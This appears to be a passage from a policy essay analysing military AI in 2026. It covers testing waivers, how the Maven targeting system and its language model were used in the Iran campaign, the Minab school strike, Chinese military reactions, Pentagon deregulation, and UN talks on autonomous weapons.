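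Some tests also provide very little protection. In the Aegis trials, crews could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of simulated attacks. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* describes programs that tested software against inaccurate models or never tested the whole system together. Dropping a bad test loses little information, but replacing it with a better one is safer, because flawed testing also contributed to delays and cost overruns.

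The timing of tests matters too. Hawley found that most serious evaluation came just before a formal deadline, when changing the design was already too expensive. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends that the Pentagon certify AI weapons before it awards the contract. That would reveal design choices while they can still be changed, but later trials with real crews would still be necessary because many problems appear only when people start using a system.

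### When a waiver is justified

Waiving a test is justified if waiting for it would probably do more harm than the test would prevent. The harm from waiting is the loss of the good the weapon would have done during the delay. The harm the test prevents is the chance that it finds a serious fault multiplied by the damage that fault would do before anyone discovered it another way.

Suppose a weapon would save five lives a month and a trial would take four months, so 20 people would die who could have been saved by fielding it now. If the trial has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would kill 50 people, it saves five lives on average, and the military should field the weapon now. If the fault could bring down an airliner with 290 people on board, the trial saves 29 lives on average, and the military should wait. Real estimates would often be little better than guesses, but an official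 who cannot even roughly estimate both the harm from waiting and the harm from skipping the trial has no basis for approving the weapon.

It also matters who approves a weapon for use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* refers to the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. For a weapon, this means the program manager, whose career depends on the schedule, should not make the final decision. The official who does should know about every serious fault already found and consider harm to allies and civilians as well as to the military's own troops.

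A careful waiver also has an end date and limits how the weapon can be used until testing is complete. A waiver is reckless if it leaves the risk open-ended or hides it from the people who will bear it. The same criteria apply to the Pentagon's AI waivers of 2026.

By this standard, sending the Joint STARS prototypes to war was reasonable, because the aircraft carried no weapons and commanders could ignore a radar picture they did not trust. The decision to field untested missile interceptors is harder to justify. They endangered few people directly, but they could have given a president false confidence in a crisis with North Korea.

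The Patriot's missing endurance test clearly fails the standard. The first modified batteries reached the Gulf in August 1990, five months before the first Scud attack, and the problem was visible in Israeli data after only eight hours of running. Even after those five months, a clear limit on continuous running time would have been enough. Restarting a battery reset its clock and took at most 90 seconds, so an order to restart every eight hours would have taken each battery out of service for less than five minutes a day.

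## The 2026 Iran campaign and what China's military took from it

The Patriot kept its reputation for years after auditors had corrected its record, whereas the Maven Smart System became widely known only in March 2026, during a war that was still unresolved in late November. The Iran campaign is the best current test of whether rivals credit a success to technology and whether they adopt that technology sooner as a result, which are the first two steps of the claim. Most of the evidence about rivals concerns China, whose military researchers were publishing their conclusions within about six weeks of the first strikes.

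### How Maven turns data into strikes

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. Together with Klare's account, it describes a process with five steps:

1. The software puts radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. In 2024 Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters for the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources.
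2. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target by distance, time to strike and fuel.
5. A person chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. The software can then use damage reports to draw up a new target list.

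Much of the time saved comes from putting the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people had in the 2003 Iraq war.

Claude, a language model from Anthropic, was added to the system in late 2024. Computer vision still finds the objects in the images, while Claude lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. Klare writes that commanders can also use the system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. An anonymous intelligence official cited by CSIS said that computer vision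 made targeting ten times faster and that language models then made it another five times faster.

Claude's contribution in Iran is less clear. The technology site The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while CSIS credits the whole platform with helping to strike that many. Demonstrations and product documents show what the software can do, but not how often targeting staff relied on each part. Claude may also not have been the only language model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), published by the left-wing outlet Truthout, reports that the government, while defending Elon Musk's data center in court, admitted using his Grok model in the bombing. CSIS names only Anthropic's model inside Maven, so Grok may have been used in another system.

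A rival that wanted to copy Maven would need to know which part made it fast. The best public measurement, of the 20-person cell, comes from exercises held mostly before Maven had a language model. This suggests that a military could get much of the benefit by connecting its databases and training image-recognition software, which is slow work but doesn't require a frontier language model.

### What the strike figures measure

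Patricia Brennan, a serving US Air Force officer, collects the campaign's most publicized figures in *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute, 2026).

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Press reports | Targets attacked |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Centcom and the White House | Targets attacked |
| Hours or days cut to seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Centcom | Time to process information |
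| 20 to 30 minutes cut to two or three seconds | Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force special operations | Time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit |

None of these figures shows how many targets the strikes destroyed or how many were the right ones. The White House said every target was military, but Klare notes that journalists documented the destruction of civilian buildings. He reports official counts of 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defense targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which together make up less than two fifths of the total.

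CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but it doesn't name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Besides the software, the United States needed enough aircraft and missiles within range to hit 1,000 targets in a day, and its planners had had years to study Iran.

The figures have also been used to estimate how carefully people checked the targets. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, or just under three minutes each (1,440 minutes ÷ 500 ≈ 2.9). The White House total gives about 340 a day, or a little over four minutes each. Both calculations assume that one team reviewed every target in turn, around the clock, and that nobody had reviewed any of them before the war. If ten teams had worked in parallel at Arquilla's pace, each target could have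 had about 29 minutes.

Maven's records probably contain the actual review times. Review times matter more for future wars than for this one, because the Air Force wants to be able to hit 1,000 targets an hour, according to Arquilla. At that rate, even 100 teams working in parallel would have only six minutes to review each target.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A second strike hit the upper floor, where children had fled to escape the first strike. Early reports put the death toll at 175 or more, but later accounts put it at 156, including 120 children.

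In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information. Cooper had told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

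The UN mission found that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to the activist site YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). A video of the missile strike would therefore have looked like a success, just as the F-117 wing's database in 1991 counted a strike on the wrong bunker as a hit.

American records still listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people planning the strike never saw the note because it was in a system that was not connected to theirs, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized by The Decoder. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Comparing old and new images would have exposed the mistake, but military experts did not know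 whether anyone had asked for a comparison. Maven's main selling point is that it combines scattered intelligence, but it could not include the analyst's note because it had no connection to the database that held it.

Accounts conflict on what part AI played in the strike. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Centcom declined to say whether AI had a role. Yet according to Klare's account of Centcom's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that nobody had supervised adequately. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites later press reports in which officials mentioned over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and warnings that were ignored. Arquilla blames AI's use of old data with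 little qualification, which goes further than the published evidence. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

These accounts may describe the same events. A person could have classified the building correctly before it became a school, the software could have passed on the old label, and a tired officer could have approved it because of automation bias. Human error would then explain the false label, and AI would at most have made the officer less likely to catch it. To show that AI made the difference, an investigator would need to know whether the same officers would have checked newer images if they had compiled a shorter list by hand. They might not have. The United States hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 without any such software, and American officials blamed outdated maps.

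Minab therefore meets half of the standard for the claim's fourth step. Comparing old and new images would probably have caught the error, but nobody has shown that anyone dropped this check to save time. A rival's victory played no part, because the United States was the country demonstrating the technology. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterward. He also points out that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies do not build them.

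### A success at targeting in an unresolved war

Cooper maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten its neighbors. The opening strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. If the war had ended then, it would have looked much like a showcase success.

The war did not end then. In June, Turse (2026) argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that the United States had achieved none of Trump's stated goals. A few days later, Turse's *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* described the terms on offer as a return to the situation before the war, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear deal. By late November, even that had not held. Khamenei's son was leading Iran, Iranian forces were still attacking American positions in the region, and few oil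 tankers were risking passage through the strait.

Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources quoted by Axios. With faster targeting, a military runs out of listed targets sooner, and more speed does not help if the enemy is still fighting by then. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

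Maven is not to blame for all of this. Former officials say the software largely did what its designers intended, and politicians chose the war's aims. Bombing campaigns without AI have also often failed to make governments give in. The disappointing outcome is evidence that fast targeting is not enough to win such a war, but not that it is ineffective.

A careful rival would therefore draw two separate conclusions. Suppose it began with even odds on each of two propositions, and take the following inputs as illustrative:

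- The first proposition is that AI lets a military attack far more targets a day. If this is true, a campaign as fast as the one in Iran has a 90 percent chance of happening. If it is false, the chance is 30 percent, because a large air force with years of preparation might manage it anyway. After the campaign, the rival's confidence rises from 50 to 75 percent (0.45 / 0.60).
- The second is that AI targeting wins wars against countries like Iran. If this is true, the chance of an unresolved war after nine months is 30 percent, and if it is false, 60 percent. The rival's confidence falls from 50 to 33 percent (0.15 / 0.45).

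By the definition used for the earlier cases, the campaign is a showcase success only in a narrow sense. Outsiders could see the pace of the strikes, and many credited it to AI, but the United States did not win the war. Such a success may still alarm a rival. Chinese planners who worry about the first days of a war over Taiwan have reason to care how many airfields and launchers the United States could hit in 24 hours, regardless of how the war in Iran had gone by November.

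The timing also makes a strong first impression more likely. Most of the dated Chinese texts on the campaign are from April and May, before the June terms and before Cooper ran short of targets. If Chinese leaders made decisions that spring, later disappointment came too late to affect those decisions.

### What Chinese military writers concluded

The most enthusiastic text is a commentary in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, the commentary called the campaign a "turning point" and the first war in which AI had been part of the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to damage assessment. It called the military's rapid conversion to AI "inevitable" and urged the PLA to speed up. Its recommendations mainly concerned battlefield awareness,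 including software that identifies and tracks an enemy and predicts its intentions.

An official Chinese newspaper credited the campaign's effectiveness to AI, which is clear evidence for the claim's first step. It is weaker evidence of what senior officers believe, because military newspapers are also meant to encourage the troops and promote policies that leaders have already chosen.

Chinese researchers have made more detailed arguments. *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*, published in Breaking Defense in August 2026, surveys them. It was written by Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer at the research firm BluePath Labs. The most useful texts come from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main center for strategy and doctrine research. Kuang Lasheng, a researcher there, argued that American AI worked quickly because people had spent years recruiting human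 sources, intercepting communications, mapping their targets' daily routines and rehearsing the strikes. Kuang warned that even a powerful algorithm is of little value if its information is unreliable or out of date.

Minab fits that warning. Kuang's argument also affects what China would need to do to match the campaign's speed. China could catch up by writing or buying better software if software produced that speed, but if it came from years of spying and mapping, China would need to prepare the same way for each country it might fight. No amount of computing power could replace that preparation.

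Other academy researchers gave AI more of the credit. On April 13, Xu Fangming wrote in PLA Daily that the war had accelerated a shift from "human-led linear killing" to networks in which AI connects many sensors and weapons. A day earlier, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei described a change from battles between forces to "systems competition", in which each side tries to break the links between the other's sensors, headquarters and weapons. Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology wrote specifically about Maven and imagined AI at every stage of an attack, including strikes by autonomous weapons. That goes beyond what Maven does.

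Several of these writers already held their views before the war, and Graham notes that some treated the war as proof that they had been right. Their texts are therefore weaker evidence that the campaign persuaded anyone. A researcher who has argued for AI-enabled networks for years has a strong motive to see their use by the United States in a war as confirmation.

AI is also much less prominent in some accounts of what China learned. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, an Indian analyst's summary from late April, lists six lessons, and none of them is mainly about AI:

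- Large numbers of cheap drones and missiles can exhaust expensive defenses. The United States fired nearly 80 SM-3 interceptors in 12 days, about a year's production.
- China's economy depends on sea routes that an enemy could close.
- Good intelligence is decisive, and Beijing believes that infiltration of Iran's leadership made the killing of senior figures possible.
- Intense fighting wears out aircraft, ships and crews within weeks.
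- Electronic warfare matters early, and underground headquarters survive.
- China could discourage American allies from hosting bases by making those bases dangerous.

Kumar and Graham read different material for different purposes, so neither list reliably ranks Chinese priorities. But anyone who read only the PLA Daily commentary would overestimate how much of the Chinese discussion was about AI. By one account, spies mattered more than software even in the killing of Khamenei, the campaign's most spectacular result.

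### Reasons to counter as well as copy

Much of the Chinese writing discusses how to defeat a system like Maven. Academy researchers noted that old or deceptive data can mislead AI-assisted targeting, and that an attack on a few important nodes, such as a command post or communications hub, can disable a capable force. Both are reasons for China to protect its own networks and prepare attacks on American ones.

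Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of China's National Defense University added data centers to a list of useful targets that also included ports, pipelines and warehouses. In May a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security made a similar point about commercial cloud services. If a military relies on AI to find targets, the data centers that run it become targets too. A rival can counter a large aircraft carrier fleet only with weapons that reach it at sea, but it could hit these data centers on land with any long-range missile.

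The war also showed Chinese analysts how to counter such a campaign, because Iran kept important forces intact by using hardened sites and moving launchers after they fired. Tang Zhichao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences expected the war to increase interest in missiles, drones and other means of keeping an enemy at a distance. Iran's drones may therefore have interested China as much as America's software did. China could follow both lessons, because they compete for the same money less directly than carriers and submarines once did.

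### Has China adopted AI any sooner?

Graham's main finding is that the war mostly confirmed ideas already behind China's modernization. He also says that the writings do not prove any change in doctrine, force structure or purchases.

Before the war, researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had already described software that would combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to generate plans and direct strikes. Such software would closely resemble Maven, so if China fields it in 2028, that will be little evidence that the war influenced China.

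China's defense budget can't yet show whether the campaign affected spending on AI. China normally announces the budget in early March, so officials would have settled the 2026 figure before the first strikes. The first budget that could reflect the campaign is due in March 2027, and the official total will probably not show how much of it goes to AI. Procurement notices are more specific, but they should be read with the same care as China's fighter purchases after 1991. A contract signed in the summer of 2026 may meet a requirement from 2024. The most convincing notice would be for something the PLA had not asked for before, especially if it cited the war.

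Kumar relays a report that Beijing used data from the war to improve its BeiDou-3 satellites' ability to detect aircraft such as the F-35. The report is hard to interpret because BeiDou is primarily a navigation system. Even if the report is true, China was working on finding stealth aircraft, which is closer to countering American technology than to adopting AI targeting.

Some states that are not American rivals have taken documented steps toward adopting military AI. The Washington Institute reports that Centcom has set up its first joint military AI task force with another country, the United Arab Emirates, and has reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia choose targets in Yemen. As with Turkish drones after 2020, the most visible adoption is among partners of the country that demonstrated the technology. But their adoption is easier to see because Washington announces its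 partnerships, while Beijing keeps its targeting systems secret. These cases show that a state need not fear the United States to adopt military AI, but they don't show that China is moving more slowly than the Emirates.

Even in the United States, it is unclear whether the war sped up adoption. On March 9, nine days into the war, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. But the order based the decision on a 2019 plan to link all the services' sensors and weapons, and Palantir claims that the number of Maven users had been doubling every six months for more than two years.

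There is even less evidence about how the war affected China's caution. PLA Daily's call for speed could encourage shortcuts, while Kuang's warning about bad data supports more testing and better maps. Either could influence the officers who run China's trials. Graham describes no change in those trials or in China's rules on human approval, but he was surveying what analysts had written about the war and might have missed one.

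China had not adopted a new strategy nine months after the Gulf War ceasefire either, and it took more than another year to do so. If a change took as long this time, counting from the first strikes on Iran, it would come around the end of 2027. We should therefore expect silence about doctrine in November 2026 whether or not the campaign eventually matters.

The Gulf War filled a gap in China's strategy, but by 2026 Chinese researchers already had a detailed picture of AI-enabled war, and they concluded from the Iran campaign that China was on the right track. That conclusion gives them an argument for more money and a faster schedule, but much less reason to change direction.

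## American testing rules and arms-control talks before and after the Iran campaign

In the spring of 2026, PLA Daily urged China's military to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon had already given its own forces a similar order, which Pete Hegseth, the department's head, signed on January 9, 50 days before the first strikes on Iran. Because the Pentagon relaxed its rule before the campaign began, the campaign cannot explain the change.

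### What the Pentagon loosened before the war

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 people to 46. Congress had created it in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge their weapons. Hegseth wrote in a memo that some of the office's functions were redundant and got in the way of fielding weapons quickly. The services run the trials themselves, while the office approves their plans and reports the results to Congress, so the cut mainly left fewer people to notice a poor trial.

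The January strategy from the Department of War (2026) went further. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of an AI system not doing what its users intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs to run on military networks. He told officials to weigh such risks "as if we were at war".

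The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in law. The board cannot waive the operational trials that Congress requires before a major weapons program goes into full production, but it can waive the department's own rules, which cover much of what the Pentagon requires of AI software. Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. The strategy requires measurements of how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and what they add to missions, but its public text does not require any measurement of how often they make mistakes.

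The board is poorly designed by the standards for a careful waiver. The under secretary for research and engineering runs it and also receives monthly progress reports on the AI projects seeking exemptions, so an official with a stake in the schedule helps decide which rules to waive. The strategy does not require waivers to expire or limit how forces may use a system while a waiver is in effect. The board's monthly decisions would show whether it waived more requirements after February 28 than before.

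Hegseth justified the strategy by referring to adversaries and an "AI arms race", though the public text does not name China or a particular war. It lists "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations among American advantages, so earlier wars may have made him more confident. Fear of China may also have played a part, and neither motive required a rival to win a war first.

In an earlier operation, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, six days before Hegseth signed the strategy. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, repeats a press report that they used Claude in the operation. Given the timing, the operation may have influenced the strategy, but the document does not mention Venezuela, and its file numbers end in 25, which suggests that staff had begun the paperwork in 2025.

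### Did the later steps go further?

The main steps after the campaign began all had roots in the January strategy.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What the January strategy already contained |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | The Pentagon raises the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight | A demand for leading companies' newest models, free of limits on lawful military use |
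| June 5 | President Trump signs a memorandum on AI in national security | Faster fielding and fewer barriers |
| July 9 | The deadline for first demonstrations of seven priority projects passes | The deadline itself |
| September 3 | An updated directive on autonomous weapons is due | A general order to bring AI guidance into line with the strategy |

The May expansion followed a dispute with Anthropic, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Anthropic does not allow customers to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The government wanted those limits removed and labeled the company a "supply chain risk" when it refused. The January strategy explains this dispute better than the war does, because Hegseth had already ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its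 AI contracts within 180 days. Adding suppliers gives evaluators more work but does not lower the standard each one must meet.

The most important step after the campaign is the White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, and the text partly supports this reading. The memorandum replaces a Biden-era one, tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and extends the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. It attributes slow adoption to earlier administrations' bureaucracy and warns that competitors are fielding AI with little human oversight. It does not mention the Iran campaign.

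The same memorandum also calls for more testing. Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI. They were also to help write a joint strategy for managing its risks, and the White House was to plan a test range for national security AI if Congress provided the money. Officials were therefore supposed to speed up purchases and build up testing at the same time, but so far there is more evidence of faster purchases than of expanded testing.

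Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgment over the use of force. The government had not published a new version by late September, about three weeks after it was due. If the update weakens that requirement, it will be the clearest loosening of the rules since the war began. But the January strategy had already ordered a review of AI guidance, so showing that the war caused the change would take evidence of motive.

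The July deadline gives a rare measure of actual adoption. Users were supposed to demonstrate the first results of seven projects within six months of the strategy. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed this deadline and had not reported on the projects' status by mid-August. It had announced one of them, Agent Network, in June, but the deadline required a demonstration. The war may have diverted the people who would have run the demonstrations, or made them seem less urgent. In either case, the department's showpiece projects fell behind schedule despite four months of fame for American military AI.

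The steps after February 28 mostly carried out or widened an existing policy. But it is too early to rule out complacency. The Patriot's reputation from 1991 did not contribute to accidents until 2003, and it did so through training and habits that would not have appeared in any policy document.

### Whether evaluators can keep up

Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers to adoption that the Pentagon removed should have been removed long ago. But they object that it did not build enough capacity to evaluate what it was fielding. They say it added suppliers without a matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or legal support.

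If each supplier releases a major new model every three months, one supplier produces four models a year to evaluate and eight produce 32. If a thorough evaluation occupies one team for the full 30 days, that team can handle about 12 models a year. The Pentagon would have needed a third of a team's time with one supplier before May, and nearly three teams with eight afterward. Without the extra teams, it would have to test each model less, field fewer models or miss the 30-day target.

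A month is plenty of time for some tests, since a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a new model overnight. It takes much longer to train analysts on the model, put them through a realistic exercise and find out whether they notice its mistakes. A 30-day target therefore puts the most time pressure on trials with real operators, which are also the most likely to expose automation bias.

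Generative models add a difficulty because they do many tasks and change often, so a military cannot test a model once and rely on the result for years. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark of how often models invent facts, on which the tested models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures come from 2025 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The wide range is more informative, because it means a good average score does not show whether a model is reliable at a particular task.

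Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because operators avoid a system whose weaknesses nobody has identified. The warship captain who delayed an AI update during fighting in 2024 is an example.

Kane and Chaudhry's criticism of the June memorandum is partly mistaken. They write that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that target comes from the January strategy, not the memorandum. They also write that it does not say which office is responsible for making sure that AI is reliable, but it does assign the work on standard testing methods to named officials. They are right that it provides no money for this work, and it does not make anyone responsible for evaluating each new model before use.

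### The government's case for speed

Hegseth reasonably argues that slow approval carries its own risks. Commercial models improve so quickly that a military that takes a year to approve one will be using an outdated and probably less reliable version. He also wants feedback from users "within days not years", which treats use in the field as a form of testing. In remarks published in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now regarded obstacles in testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

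This approach suits some of the department's projects better than others. One of the seven gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff, who can usually spot a bad summary and correct it easily. Targeting errors are harder to catch. Officers who approve a strike on the wrong building may learn of the mistake only from casualty reports, as in Minab, and some mistakes are never discovered. The strategy nevertheless sets the same 30-day goal for every level of the military and every kind of use. A better rule would approve office software quickly but hold back models that help choose targets until operators had tried them in realistic exercises.

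The campaign also brought more scrutiny. On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, because the software leaves them less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that their concern extended beyond weapons that select and attack targets on their own. This exposes a gap in Directive 3000.09, which deals with weapons and so largely leaves out targeting software like Maven. The hearing itself changed no rules, but it shows that a visible success can produce demands for caution as well as for speed.

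### American diplomacy turned before the war

The United States had also become less willing to accept international limits before the campaign. In 2024 it voted for a UN resolution on the risks of military AI. On November 6, 2025, it voted against a similar one, which passed a General Assembly committee by 166 to 5. The other opponents were Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. It also opposed a second resolution, on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems.

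The same change appeared at the summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China had not. In both forums the American position changed after Trump returned to office in January 2025 and before the bombing of Iran, so the change of government explains it better than a battlefield success does.

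### Geneva during the war

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2024 a group of government experts had been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group met in Geneva on March 2, two days after the first strikes on Iran.

More states called for negotiations during that week. In September 2025, 42 countries had said the draft was a good enough basis for a treaty, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Varella reports that the number was still just over 40 when the March session opened and had passed 70 when it closed. This is the opposite of the loss of caution the claim predicts.

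The war may not have caused the increase. A group of African states joined the call as a bloc, and governments usually need more than a few days to agree on a joint position. The experts' mandate was also running out, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, so undecided countries had reason to choose that spring even without the war.

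At the same session, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella, who works for a peace organization that supports a ban, connects this refusal to AI targeting in Iran and the dispute with Anthropic. The connection is plausible, but it is Varella's own inference. The American votes of November 2025 suggest that the delegation would have resisted strong language even without the war.

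The experts agreed on a text in early September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. Later that month, the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced major cuts on the final day. IANS's summary of that report, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), says one deleted provision would have required people to review targets chosen by AI. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that they removed requirements for systems to be predictable and reliable. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

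Of the deleted provisions, the one on human review of targets is the most closely related to what happened in Iran. The country that had demonstrated AI in battle worked with one of its rivals to remove it, which is hard to explain as a race between them. A simpler explanation is that both wanted to avoid restrictions on their own weapons.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's 128 member states met in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

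In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposed wording changed on the last night. On Friday, supporters of legal rules offered a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

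The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an agreement, and governments will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, quoted in the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also praised the result but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short.

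The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The outcome is therefore a poor measure of how cautious governments are in general, since a weak result reflects the views of the most reluctant states. Even if each of the 128 members independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only about 28 percent of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28).

### Did the campaign change any government's position?

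No government in these accounts of the Geneva talks changed its position and cited the Iran campaign. National statements would be better evidence, since journalists rarely record why a delegation changed position. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, does write that the use of autonomous weapons in several wars, including in Iran, triggered the call for a treaty. But Guterres and many governments had been calling for one long before 2026, so at most these wars made the call more urgent.

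The main opponents of binding rules had also been reluctant before the campaign. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records that Russia voted against a General Assembly committee's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Israel abstained that year and was among the opponents of binding rules in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. It voted against the resolution on military AI in November 2025, so its position probably hardened before the campaign too.

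Support among other states did not fall after the campaign. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* lists 164 votes for the committee's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 156 in November 2025. The group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes for the October 2026 version. The wording changes from year to year, so a difference of seven votes means little, but a general retreat from limits would probably have shown up in these totals.

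China's position is the hardest to judge. It abstained on the 2023 resolution, and the reports from Geneva list the United States, Russia and Israel, but not China, as opponents of binding rules in November 2026. Beijing may have been willing to accept some limits, or Chinese diplomats may have had no need to object because Russia was already objecting.
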